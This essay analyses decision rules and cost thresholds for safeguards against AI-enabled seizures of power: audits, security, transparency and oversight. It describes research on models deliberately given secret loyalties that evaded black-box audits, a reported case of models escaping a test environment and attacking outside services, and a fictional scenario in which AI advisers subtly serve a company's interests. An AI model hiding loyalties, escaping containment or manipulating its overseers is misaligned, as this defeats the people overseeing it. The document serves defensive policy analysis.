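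More strangely, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is best under minimax regret. Suppose someone proposes a ban on all military AI, which would cost 45 units and remove nine tenths of the risk. At 10%, the ban's expected loss is 45 + 10, or 55. The lowest expected loss was previously 65, so the light package's regret rises from 16 to 26. The heavy restriction's largest regret remains 24.9, because it occurs at the other end of the range, and the ban's largest regret is about 45. Minimax regret now selects the heavy restriction instead of the light package.

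The government has learned nothing about the risk or either of its original measures, and it still does not intend to adopt the ban. An activist could therefore shift the recommendation from the light measure to the heavy one by proposing something extreme, and a government could shift it back by declaring the proposal unrealistic. Defenders of the rule might answer that a missed opportunity is a real loss, so the recommendation should depend on which options are available. That seems reasonable when the extra option is available, but people often disagree about which drastic measures a government could adopt.

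### Testing the options against many scenarios

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed an approach called robust decision making. Analysts start with the options, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis experts first agree on probabilities and then look for the best option. The analysts run each option through many scenarios to find the conditions under which it fails. They can then improve the option, or ask whether those conditions are plausible enough to matter. They generally prefer an option that does acceptably well in most scenarios to one that does best in a single scenario.

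For the light package, the analysts might vary the probability of seizure and the share of the risk that the package removes. The package does worse than doing nothing whenever the product of these two numbers is below 0.1%. At a probability of 1%, it must remove a tenth of the risk to break even. At 10% it must remove a hundredth, and at 0.1% it must remove all of it. Someone who dislikes the package can then say whether they doubt that a seizure is likely or that the audits would work, and the two doubts would call for different research.

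This approach still requires a definition of "acceptable". Suppose a government wants to keep the expected loss below 30 units. Doing nothing meets this limit at probabilities up to 3%, the light package up to about 3.6%, and the heavy restriction only up to 1.25%, so the light package is the most robust choice. If the limit is 70 units, doing nothing meets it up to 7%, the light package up to about 8.6%, and the heavy restriction across the whole range, so the heavy restriction is the most robust choice.

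The preferred option changes at a limit of 49 units. A more tolerant government chooses the harsher measure because the heavy restriction uses up 25 units whatever happens, which would leave only 5 under a limit of 30. No fact about AI determines the right limit, and a government that had already settled on a policy could pick a limit to suit it.

Preferring options that succeed in "most" scenarios can also reintroduce weights that no one has defended. If analysts test ten scenarios with a high probability of seizure and two with a low one, counting successes gives the high probabilities five times as much weight as the low ones. In this example the ranking doesn't depend on the count, because each option fails only above a certain probability, but it easily could if several quantities were uncertain.

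### An application to climate policy

Climate researchers have used these methods more than AI researchers have. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compared minimax regret with averaging across 100 models of the climate and the economy. The models combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, five estimates of economic damage, and two assumptions about when people could start removing more carbon dioxide than they emit. For each model, the researchers calculated the path of emission cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that model were correct. They then tested every path in every model and measured how far it fell short of the best path for that model.

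The path with the smallest maximum regret reached zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths took longer, and about 30% took until after 2100. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model equal weight and maximised average welfare, the path reached zero nearly thirty years later. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and ranged from 1.8°C to 5°C. Under the path with the smallest maximum regret, it averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C.

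The result arises because emitting too much was worse than emitting too little. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best path led to about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The largest regret from overshooting was about fifteen times the largest from undershooting. The highest regrets came mainly from models in which warming slows economic growth year after year, rather than only reducing output in the year it occurs.

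In the running example, the asymmetry is much weaker. Doing nothing when the probability is 10% has a regret of 35, while adopting the heavy restriction when it is 0.01% has a regret of 24.9. Under minimax regret, the best choice is therefore rapid action on climate change but only a modest safeguard against seizure. Whether the rule favors drastic precautions depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other.

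Another comparison makes it harder to tell how much of the climate result comes from the rule. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the candidate path with the smallest average regret, and it too reached zero emissions in 2050. With equal weights, that path must also have the highest average welfare of all the candidates, because the best achievable result in each model is the same for every path, so subtracting it can't change the ranking. In the running example, the average regrets of 9.0, 4.4 and 17.3 put the three options in the same order as their average losses of 27.8, 23.2 and 36.1.

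Averaging therefore also favours zero emissions by 2050 when the choice is limited to the 100 candidates. The slower path came from a separate calculation that allowed any path. This difference in the available paths, rather than aversion to regret, may explain part of the thirty-year gap.

The study also explores climate damage more widely than the cost of cutting emissions. It includes five accounts of damage, but both of its cost accounts come from the same earlier model. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their paths never change as people learn more. If rapid cuts could turn out far more expensive than expected, the regret from acting too fast might be much larger. The running example has the same weakness, because it treats the heavy restriction's cost of 25 units as certain.

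### Where does the range end?

Dominitz and Manski don't think decision theory can show that worst-case choice, minimax regret or averaging is the most intelligent rule. They think intelligence lies mainly in choosing which possibilities to consider. People who consider too few may discard a good option because another wrongly seems to dominate it, and those who consider too many ignore what they know. The table shows what each rule recommends in the running example for several ranges.

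| Range considered | Permitted by Levi's rule | Worst-case choice | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.01% to 1% | Nothing, light | Light | Light (narrowly) |
| 0.01% to 10% | Nothing, light, heavy | Heavy | Light |
| 0.01% to 20% | Nothing, light, heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| 1% to 10% | Light, heavy | Heavy | Light |

Minimax regret favors the heavy restriction over the light package once the top of the range passes about 12%. Davidson's 10% is below that point, but his figure with a second route added (19%) and the AI Futures Project's highest guess (20%) are above it. A government using minimax regret must therefore adopt the heavy restriction if it includes either of the higher figures in its range, and it doesn't need to judge how likely that figure is to be right.

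Refusing to assign weights doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Someone who leaves democratic decline out of the comparison may end up with a range that stops at 0.1%, and under every rule, the recommendation will then be to do nothing. A government that uses an average could include 20% with a weight of one in a hundred, but a range must either include 20% or leave it out, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A small disagreement about whether an estimate is credible can therefore completely change the recommendation.

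More data of the same kind may not help either. Dominitz and Manski discuss a related problem in surveys that many people don't answer. If the response rate stays the same, surveying more people gives more precise estimates for those who answer but no information about those who don't. Only a different kind of data or a further assumption can provide that information, and stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. A longer list of past coups would have the same limitation, because none of them involved an army of machines.

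They advise starting from weak assumptions and strengthening them gradually, checking what each one adds. In the running example, we could start from the full range and then assume that AI makes seizure at least ten times as likely as the lowest estimate. This raises the bottom of the range to 0.1%, and Levi's rule still permits all three options. The rule excludes doing nothing only if the assumed factor is more than fifty.

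### What can be defended without weights?

Even without weights, a government can reject wasteful safeguards. A package that cost 5 units and removed 15% of the risk would be worse than the light package at every probability, so the government could drop it without first settling how large the risk is. People who disagree a hundredfold about the risk could therefore still work together on making audits cheaper and more effective.

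There is a reasonable case for the light package as insurance against a bad mistake. If the probability is between 0.01% and 10%, the package is never more than 16 units worse than the best option, while doing nothing can be 35 units worse. Someone who accepts that range and cares mainly about avoiding large errors should prefer the package. But a sceptic can reject minimax regret because adding an option can change how it ranks the others, or can prefer to avoid a definite cost when the benefit may be tiny. I don't think either response is irrational, so a wide range of probabilities isn't enough by itself to oblige a government to act.

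New evidence could change this by raising the whole range. If everyone agrees that a discovery multiplies the odds of seizure by ten, 0.01% rises to about 0.1% and 10% to about 53%. The highest odds are still roughly a thousand times the lowest, so the disagreement is as wide as before, and the lowest estimate is still below the light package's threshold. A single audit that found a secret loyalty might therefore not be enough to rule out doing nothing, but several independent findings could be.

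Without such evidence, doing nothing remains permissible unless some measure is worth its cost even at the lowest probability in the range. The light package would meet that condition only if it cost a fiftieth of what it does now, or if side benefits covered almost all of its cost.

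## Which safeguards are worth having even if the risk is small?

Some safeguards would pay for themselves even if nobody ever tried to seize power. Strong security on an AI company's servers, for example, keeps out thieves as well as plotters. If the savings from fewer thefts cover the cost of that security, a government can require it without first deciding which past events resemble an AI-enabled coup.

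Strictly, a no-regret measure is at least as good as doing nothing at every probability in the range. A low-regret measure may waste something, but only a little. The light package is low-regret because it wastes about 1 unit if the probability of seizure is 0.01%, whereas the heavy restriction wastes about 25. The light package is no-regret only if it also does enough good in other ways.

### How large must the side benefits be?

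Let b be a safeguard's side benefit, meaning everything it is worth apart from preventing seizures. The safeguard is better than doing nothing if b + prL is greater than c, so the threshold probability falls to

threshold probability = (c − b) / (L × r)

The table shows the effect on the light package, which costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000.

| Side benefit (units) | Threshold probability |
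|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.05% |
| 0.98 | 0.01% |

With a side benefit of 0.98 units, the threshold reaches the bottom of the range and the package becomes no-regret. The prior hardly affects this result. Lowering the bottom of the range a hundredfold, to one in a million, raises the required side benefit only from 0.98 to 0.9998 units. The result depends on whether the package costs 1 unit and provides about 1 unit of other benefits, and people can investigate both without a theory of coups. The heavy restriction would need side benefits of almost 25 units to become no-regret.

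A smaller side benefit can still be enough to justify the light package for many people. Without one, the package is justified only if the 10% estimate gets at least 1.4% of the weight. A side benefit of 0.5 units lowers the threshold to 0.25%. The other three estimates average 0.37%, so the package is then justified even if the 10% estimate gets no weight.

Side benefits are easy to overstate, because only those that the safeguard adds should count. A law requiring locks adds nothing if the company would have bought them anyway. Protection against another speculative danger should also be discounted for the chance that the danger never arises.

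In his interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that most measures against coups also help against misaligned AI. Suppose the light package removes a twentieth of the risk of AI takeover, and that a takeover would also do 1,000 units of harm. This benefit is worth 5 units if the probability of takeover is 10%, roughly Davidson's figure, but only 0.005 units if it is 0.01%. The probability would have to be at least about 2% for this benefit alone to make the package no-regret. Many people think seizure is very unlikely because they doubt that AI will become capable enough to make it possible, and this is also a reason to doubt takeover. Davidson's point should therefore matter to someone moderately worried about both risks, but a sceptic about both will want evidence that the package also reduces theft and fraud.

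The main exception Davidson named is merging AI development into a single project. As 80,000 Hours points out, a sole developer would feel less of the competitive pressure that tempts companies to skimp on safety, but there would be no rival to check whoever ran it. Davidson thought that a very well-designed single project might still be safer than present arrangements, because so little now restrains companies or governments, and that several regulated projects would be safer still. Centralizing reduces one risk but increases another, so it can't be a no-regret safeguard.

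A package can also pass the test while part of it fails. Suppose better security costs 0.3 units and brings 1.2 units of other benefits, while audits cost 0.7 and bring none. The package passes because its benefits of 1.2 exceed its total cost of 1.0, but a sceptic should fund only the security. It therefore makes sense to judge each measure separately.

### Safeguards inside AI companies

Forethought recommends all seven measures in the table, which also shows who would probably pay for each one and what else it would protect against.

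| Measure | Who pays | Other dangers it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Security inside AI companies | Companies, partly through slower research | Theft by foreign states, AI systems that escape their tests |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Companies, or whoever hires the auditors | Foreign sabotage, AI takeover |
| Training AI to follow the law | Companies, and users whose requests it blocks | Fraud, hacking and other crime |
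| Whistleblower protection | Companies, through leaks and legal claims | Fraud, hidden accidents |
| Transparency | Companies, through lost secrets | AI takeover, badly informed policy |
| Access for legislatures and auditors | Companies, and public bodies that need expert staff | Unrepaired software flaws |
| Several suppliers for government AI | Taxpayers | Faults common to every system |

Security is the safeguard with the strongest case even if the risk of a seizure of power is small, because weak security is already causing harm. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, well-resourced states can already steal a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

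But protection against outsiders won't stop a chief executive who controls access to the models. Forethought recommends having different teams control different stages of development, having several people review all the code, and logging all access to models without guardrails. It also suggests computing a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and keeping copies in several safe places, so that anyone could check whether the model had been altered. A fingerprint costs little and would reveal tampering by a foreign intruder as readily as by a disloyal executive.

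Controls on the company's own staff are more burdensome, because researchers constantly retrain models and any training run could produce a model that ignores its rules. Forethought admits that many of these controls could slow research, and it supports them with arguments rather than test results. It proposes that a "red team" try to plant a loyalty in a model under realistic conditions, which would be a good test of the controls. For now, basic security seems to be no-regret, while controls strict enough to bind the chief executive are at best low-regret.

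The most direct evidence on audits for secret loyalties is discouraging. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports on models deliberately built with such loyalties, which it says nobody had done before. It describes the loyalties as more flexible than a backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed response, but less general than a human spy's. It reports that they escaped black-box audits, in which the auditor can question a model but can't look inside it. The researchers also trained models on data of which only 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% carried the loyalty, and paired this with monitoring of the training data.

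This supports Forethought's view that auditors need to do much more than question the model. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal workings, the training data, and ideally the training code with a full history of changes. Nobody has yet shown that even such costly access would be enough to catch a skilled team. A cheap audit might remove almost none of the risk of seizure and be worth doing only for its side benefits. Those could be real, since a foreign agent might also plant a loyalty in a model, and 80,000 Hours notes that such audits make it harder for AI systems, as well as people, to tamper with a model's goals. On present evidence, a small programme of audits and research is low-regret, but it would be hard to convince a sceptic that it is no-regret.

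Training AI systems to obey the law would stop them from helping someone seize power illegally, and it would also hinder fraud and hacking. But the training might fail when it is most needed. Forethought concedes that developers can't yet make models reliably resist people who are determined to misuse them. A plot might also look harmless in any single conversation, because lobbying is legal and people often look for security flaws in order to fix them. Companies would therefore need to record how people use their models and look for suspicious patterns over time.

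The law is also an uncertain guide. Filan observed that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and worried that AI systems bound to the law could make countries too stable. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of this duty might lock in too much. He suggested that in disputed cases, AI could follow its best prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if acting in good faith. A general duty to obey the law isn't a no-regret safeguard, because it could have bad side effects as well as good ones.

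Forethought proposes a narrower rule that looks better, under which AI systems would refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or bypass a company's security. Planting a loyalty may not be illegal today, so a general duty to obey the law might not prevent it. Few honest users would miss this kind of help, although researchers who build test models would need an exemption.

### Safeguards that involve outsiders

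Whistleblower protection costs little and is already useful wherever a company hides fraud or accidents. People plotting to seize power also trust each other less when any of them could safely report the plot. Davidson thought a company that told its staff to keep quiet about a coup would fail, because employees belong to the wider society and would talk. But people can only report a plot they know about, and a chief executive who had replaced most employees with AI systems would have few people left who could report one. Forethought suggests that AI systems should themselves alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This could make up for the missing employees, though false alarms might make it much more burdensome than protecting people. Ordinary whistleblower protection is probably worth having however small the risk of seizure, even if it does less to prevent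 seizure as automation advances.

Transparency matters most for models that a company uses only internally. If the public sees only last year's systems, a few people can gain a large advantage unnoticed. IFP wants companies to publish how far their internal models outperform their public ones, and how much computing power they devote to each kind of work. It argues that publishing industry-wide technical measurements would reveal little, because most leading American and Chinese companies already understand them. There is precedent for such disclosure, as OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. Davidson added that monitoring large uses of computing power would help detect both misaligned AI and coups, although people worried about coups would pay more attention to uses that the company had officially approved.

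The downside of disclosure depends on how much companies must reveal and to whom. Requiring them to share general measurements of capability is probably worthwhile even if the risk of a seizure of power is small. That isn't true for details of a new breakthrough, because a rival or a foreign state could use them. For sensitive details, Forethought recommends telling several groups at once, including employees, auditors and legislators from every major party. Sending reports to one government department has a smaller downside, but it doesn't inform the other people who might have to stop a head of state.

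The same problem affects early access to the most capable systems. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. IFP regards early access as useful for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. This is a substantial side benefit, and the order shows that such access is practical.

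However, the order is an incomplete protection against seizure because it gives early access to the executive branch but not to Congress or independent auditors. The process is also confidential. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asks the president to release the framework behind the order. Extending early access to a legislature's own experts would probably be worthwhile even if the risk is small, since the government already has a process for sharing models. Sharing every ability with everyone would be harder to justify, because some military and hacking abilities are dangerous when many people have them. Forethought would share strategic planning abilities widely, give hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems, and have several government bodies supervise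 weapons design.

Buying military AI from several suppliers protects against a secret loyalty that any one of them has built into its system. Davidson suggested letting one company's system control a robot while another company's system can shut it down. Two companies could also use their models to audit each other's. These checks work only if the systems are independent, and how the systems are arranged matters as much as the number of suppliers.

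Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of having delivered a secretly loyal system. If either system can stop a robot, a plotter needs both to be disloyal, and the chance of that is 0.25%. If the army instead gives half its robots to each supplier, the chance that at least one half is disloyal is 9.75%, nearly twice the risk from a single supplier. A loyal half could fight back, but Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups.

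Buying from two suppliers also makes no difference if both systems obey an unlawful order from the president. Its main side benefit is protection against faults that affect every copy of a system at once, as when computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Whether that justifies paying for two systems depends on what the government is buying. The extra cost may be small for office software but very large for weapons.

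### Two programmes built on this reasoning

IFP's report contains 23 recommendations, most of which concern automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for slowing such research. IFP thinks the risks are hard to evaluate but serious enough to justify preparation. Under one of its five criteria, effectively a test for low regret, a policy should impose little burden or deliver clear benefits even if the feared developments prove unlikely. Another is that a policy shouldn't create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

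IFP lists concentration of power among three main risks, along with loss of control and new capabilities that favour attackers. It fears that a company whose internal systems pull far ahead of its public ones could gain an advantage in hacking or persuasion, although it calls this speculative. About five of the 23 recommendations bear on that danger:

- Companies should publish information about their internal AI research.
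- Congress should require incident reports, whistleblower protection and published descriptions of how companies want their models to behave.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI systems, should get at least $84 million a year and be able to place staff inside companies.
- Government should invest in cybersecurity, possibly including a new office to look for "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally until something triggers a hidden goal.
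- Government should set security standards for model weights and build a secure facility to test them. IFP cites estimates of $37–50 million for a first version and $277–345 million for a full-scale one.

Most of the rest are about export controls, electricity, data centres, defences against biological attack or ways to verify international agreements, and have little direct connection with seizing power.

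The threshold formula can be applied to the Center's $84 million budget. If a seizure in the United States would cost $10 trillion and the Center removed 1% of the risk, the budget would be worthwhile without any side benefits at a seizure probability above 0.084% a year. The $10 trillion and 1% figures are guesses. The threshold is higher than the historical rate of about 0.024% for coups in mature democracies and lower than the 1% for all countries, so the answer again depends on the reference class. If the Center's work on hacking and biological weapons were worth $60 million a year, the threshold would fall to 0.024%, and even the lower rate would roughly justify the remaining $24 million.

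Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar list from a more sceptical starting point. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, whose effects will spread over decades. Much as in their essay on risk estimates, they want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. They call their approach resilience: acting now so that society can absorb shocks and limit the damage.

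Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and describe three as "no regret". One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. Another builds knowledge and skill through research, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers. A third includes early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The fourth group promotes competition, open models and a diversity of regulators. These measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't call them "no regret", but they would still pursue them cautiously.

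Two features of this scheme limit its use against seizure. First, spreading power among several suppliers and giving many people access to AI belong mainly in the fourth group, so some of the measures aimed most directly at concentrated power fail the test. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor use "no regret" to mean that a measure helps whatever happens with AI, which is weaker than the definition used here. A measure can help in every case and still cost more than it is worth. For example, protecting a free press is useful, but a large subsidy for newspapers could be a bad way to do it.

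In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments neglect such measures even when nearly everyone supports them. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to spend money and cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but the two had yet to see concrete federal action. A measure that is no-regret for a country can therefore still be neglected, because those who would pay for it have little reason to volunteer when the benefits go to others.

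### What have governments and companies already promised?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI companies to publish risk-management frameworks that also cover models used only internally. SB 53 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An employee who discovered a secret loyalty might qualify, but if planting one isn't illegal, they would have to show that the danger was catastrophic. IFP points out that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, where a secret loyalty could pass from one generation of systems to the next. It also says that neither law would have forced OpenAI to disclose the July break-out.

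Several federal bills would go further. IFP describes one that would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models, and to send confidential risk assessments to the Department of Commerce. Another would strengthen protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. A discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. All three could make a seizure of power harder to hide, but IFP says new legislation would still be needed to make companies publish how they intend their models to behave.

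In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim to hold each committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

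According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the monitoring focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI systems that break into other systems. No part of the accord is directed at seizure of power. It sets no common testing method, so any auditor could ignore secret loyalties entirely. Its promises all concern companies, so it does nothing to restrain a head of state. It could still be useful, because a check for loyalties would be easier to add later if an auditor already has access to a company's models and a board committee already receives the auditor's reports.

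### Do side benefits show that seizure deserves priority?

Some safeguards, such as basic security, would be worth having even if AI-enabled coups were impossible. A security engineer, a fraud investigator and someone worried about AI takeover could each recommend many of the same safeguards for their own reasons. The case for these strictly no-regret safeguards therefore doesn't show that seizure of power deserves more attention than those other concerns.

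The objection is weaker when the question is how much of each measure to buy. Suppose a basic audit costs 0.5 units and has side benefits of 0.6, so everyone should buy it. Extending it to look for loyalty to the company's own leaders costs another 0.5, adds only 0.1 in side benefits and removes a tenth of the risk of seizure. The extension is worth buying if the probability of seizure is above (0.5 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1), or 0.4%. Someone whose average probability is 2.8% should therefore buy it, but people who ignore seizure never will.

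Current spending suggests such gaps exist. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent extreme concentration of power through AI. As of September 2025, it knew of one public grant round for this work, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Researchers also built test models for several kinds of misalignment before anyone built one with a narrow secret loyalty.

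Neglect doesn't prove that more money would be well spent, and people worried about foreign sabotage or AI takeover could fund much of the research on hidden goals. But those worries give them little reason to question instructions from a company's own chief executive or the president, which an auditor looking for foreign saboteurs would normally treat as legitimate. These leaders would also have to approve the deeper audits meant to restrain them. Such audits would probably remain underfunded unless people took the risk of a seizure of power seriously. Their side benefits are small, so the case for them still depends on how likely a seizure is.

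## Could safeguards against seizure make matters worse?

A safeguard could raise the probability of a seizure of power, a possibility the calculations so far have left out. For example, a law that lets officials inspect and direct AI companies might stop a chief executive from seizing power but help a president do so. Not knowing whether a measure will lower or raise the risk is called sign uncertainty. It weakens the case for acting, because a safeguard that backfires wastes the money spent on it and also makes a seizure more likely.

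### How could a safeguard backfire?

In her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, discusses several ways safeguards could backfire. For example, warnings could give ideas to people who want power. The idea of an army that obeys a single person is too obvious to keep secret, so repeating it probably tells ambitious leaders little. Technical details are riskier to publish. The experiments in which auditors missed secret loyalties help auditors find gaps in their methods, but they could also help a plotter choose a loyalty that would go undetected.

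Warnings could also start a scramble for power. Someone with no great wish to rule might try to seize power because they expect a rival to do it first. A president who feared the heads of AI companies might replace them with loyal allies and sincerely see this as a precaution. People have less reason to act first if they can see that safeguards constrain their rivals, so warnings seem more dangerous without safeguards.

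Hadshar adds that publicity could provoke opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power, and that a measure that restrains one group could empower another. She recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and prefers work on audits and transparency to detailed studies of how a plot might succeed. She also thinks that most people should keep the risk in mind for now and not work on it directly, which is sensible advice for individuals. But softer language also has a drawback, because voters are unlikely to demand protection from a danger that nobody describes plainly.

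### How confident must we be that a safeguard works?

Suppose the light package cuts the probability of seizure by a fifth if it works and raises it by a fifth if it backfires. Let q be our confidence that it works. On average, the package then removes a share 0.2q − 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2(2q − 1), of the risk. It costs 1 unit and a seizure costs 1,000, so at a probability of seizure p it is worth having if

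1,000 × p × 0.2 × (2q − 1) > 1

which gives

q > 1/2 + 0.25% / p

At the average probability of seizure, 2.8%, we must be about 59% confident that the package works. The table shows how the required confidence changes with that probability.

| Probability of seizure | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52.5% |
| 2.8% | 59% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.6% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 100% |
| Below 0.5% | No level is enough |

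At 2.8%, the requirement isn't very demanding, though merely suspecting that the package does more good than harm wouldn't meet it. It is very demanding for anyone who heavily discounts rough estimates. The earlier correction for unreliable evidence gave a probability of 0.52%, at which supporting the package requires 98% confidence, a level few people could honestly claim for any new policy.

A package may also have no effect. At 2.8%, the chance that it works must then exceed the chance that it backfires by 18 percentage points. A 40% chance of working, 20% of backfiring and 40% of no effect would be just enough. The required confidence also rises, from 59% to 73%, if a backfire would raise the risk by two fifths instead of one fifth.

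We need more confidence to justify the heavy restriction, even if the probability of seizure is known to be 10%. If the restriction cuts the risk by three fifths when it works and raises it by three fifths when it backfires, we must be 71% confident that it will work for it to be better than doing nothing, and 87% confident for it to be better than a light package that is certain to work.

Side benefits help less when the package could backfire. Even if they cover its whole cost, the required confidence falls only to 50%. A package that looked no-regret when the only question was how much it would help could cause serious harm. If the probability of seizure is 10% and the package backfires, it adds 20 units to the expected loss, far more than a side benefit of 1 unit can offset.

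These figures assume that the chance of backfiring is the same however likely a seizure is. That chance might be highest where seizure is most likely, because a leader strong enough to make seizure likely might also be able to turn auditors against rivals. If the package worked in the three safer cases of the running example but backfired in the 10% case, it would add 4.4 units to the average expected loss, before counting its cost.

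### Government oversight of AI companies

Oversight of AI companies can both lower and raise the risk of a seizure of power. Inspectors with access to a company's models and records make it harder for a chief executive to plant a secret loyalty in the models. But Hadshar notes that oversight could also make it easier for government officials to seize power. They would learn which systems are most capable, and might gain authority over who uses those systems and what instructions the systems follow.

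Suppose the 2.8% probability is divided between seizures by company leaders and seizures by government leaders. Oversight costs 1 unit and halves the risk from company leaders. The table shows how much oversight can increase the risk from government leaders before it does more harm than good.

| Share of the risk from company leaders | Largest acceptable rise in the risk from government leaders |
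|---|---|
| Three quarters | 136% |
| Half | 43% |
| A quarter | 12% |

People who agree about the total probability can therefore disagree about oversight because they fear different people seizing power. Someone who finds a seizure by the government scarier, as Scott Alexander does, should accept only oversight that barely strengthens the president, while someone who worries mainly about company chief executives can accept oversight that strengthens the president much more.

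Companies might also capture the body that is meant to oversee them. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, obtains three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. The models are furthering Apex's interests in subtle ways that less advanced systems can't detect. The council fails to give the government control over Apex and increases the company's influence over the government.

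A story can't show how likely any of this is, but it suggests what to look for in a proposal. Oversight is safer if inspectors can examine models but can't give them orders, if they report to the legislature and independent auditors as well as the executive, and if they don't rely on the inspected company's own AI to interpret what they find. The American arrangement for early access to new models does poorly on the second point because it informs only the executive branch. It could still help prevent a company from seizing power, but by itself it may make it easier for the government to do so.

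### What if a safeguard increases another risk?

Preventing seizure could make other disasters more likely. Hadshar says concentrating power might reduce danger in two ways besides easing the pressure on developers to neglect safety. A war between great powers couldn't happen if one country held all the power, and terrorists would find it harder to build biological weapons if only one organisation had AI able to help them.

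The tradeoff between AI takeover and seizure is large enough to change a decision. Suppose that merging all developers into one project would cut the probability of AI takeover from 10% to 8%, and that a takeover would be as bad as a seizure. The merger would then be justified unless it raised the probability of seizure by more than two percentage points, from 2.8% to above 4.8%. Nobody can currently estimate either effect precisely enough to make that comparison with confidence.

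If the probability of seizure is 2.8%, the light package lowers it by about 0.56 percentage points, and its cost offsets 0.1 points of that benefit. The package therefore stops being worthwhile if it raises the probability of takeover by more than 0.46 points. If the probability of takeover is 10%, that is a relative increase of less than 5%, so a safeguard that made competition between companies only slightly more reckless could cancel its own benefit.

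Hadshar answers that other measures, including regulation, international agreements and better technical safety, can reduce takeover, war and misuse. She also points out that the route to a single dominant power could be dangerous, because competitors who expect the winner to rule have more reason to take risky bets and to attack each other before they lose. A world with one AI developer might be safer than a world with ten, but trying to get there might be more dangerous than either. She doesn't claim to know whether concentrated power would on balance increase or reduce the other risks from AI.

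Wider access to AI creates the opposite problem, because it gives more people the means to do harm as well as more power. Sharing dangerous abilities only with a few independent institutions avoids much of this problem, but each additional institution is another place from which a spy could steal the system.

### Can we know which way the effects point?

Some philosophers think we may have no idea whether our actions do more good than harm overall. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves separates a harmless form of this worry from a serious one. In one of her examples, you help an old lady across the road and delay other people by a few seconds. The delay changes when some of them conceive children, and so which children are born. One of those children, or one of their descendants, might become a murderous dictator.

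Such effects cancel out in expectation, though not in reality, where the total of many independent effects that are equally likely to be good or bad tends to move further from zero as their number grows. You have no more reason to think that helping will produce the dictator than that walking past will, so the possibility shouldn't affect your choice. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that you can still act on expected value.

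Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have specific reasons to think one option's indirect effects are better, other specific reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the future population, perhaps in either direction, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. According to *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and the problem is worse than she believes.

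Government oversight of AI companies fits her description of complex cluelessness. The arguments that it stops chief executives from seizing power rest on different evidence from the arguments that it helps presidents do so, and no standard method combines the two. We could respond by using a range of probabilities that oversight does more good than harm. Suppose our confidence that the light package works ranges from 40% to 80%. If the probability of seizure is 2.8%, the package would lose an average of 2.1 units at 40% confidence and gain an average of 2.3 at 80%, after subtracting its cost.

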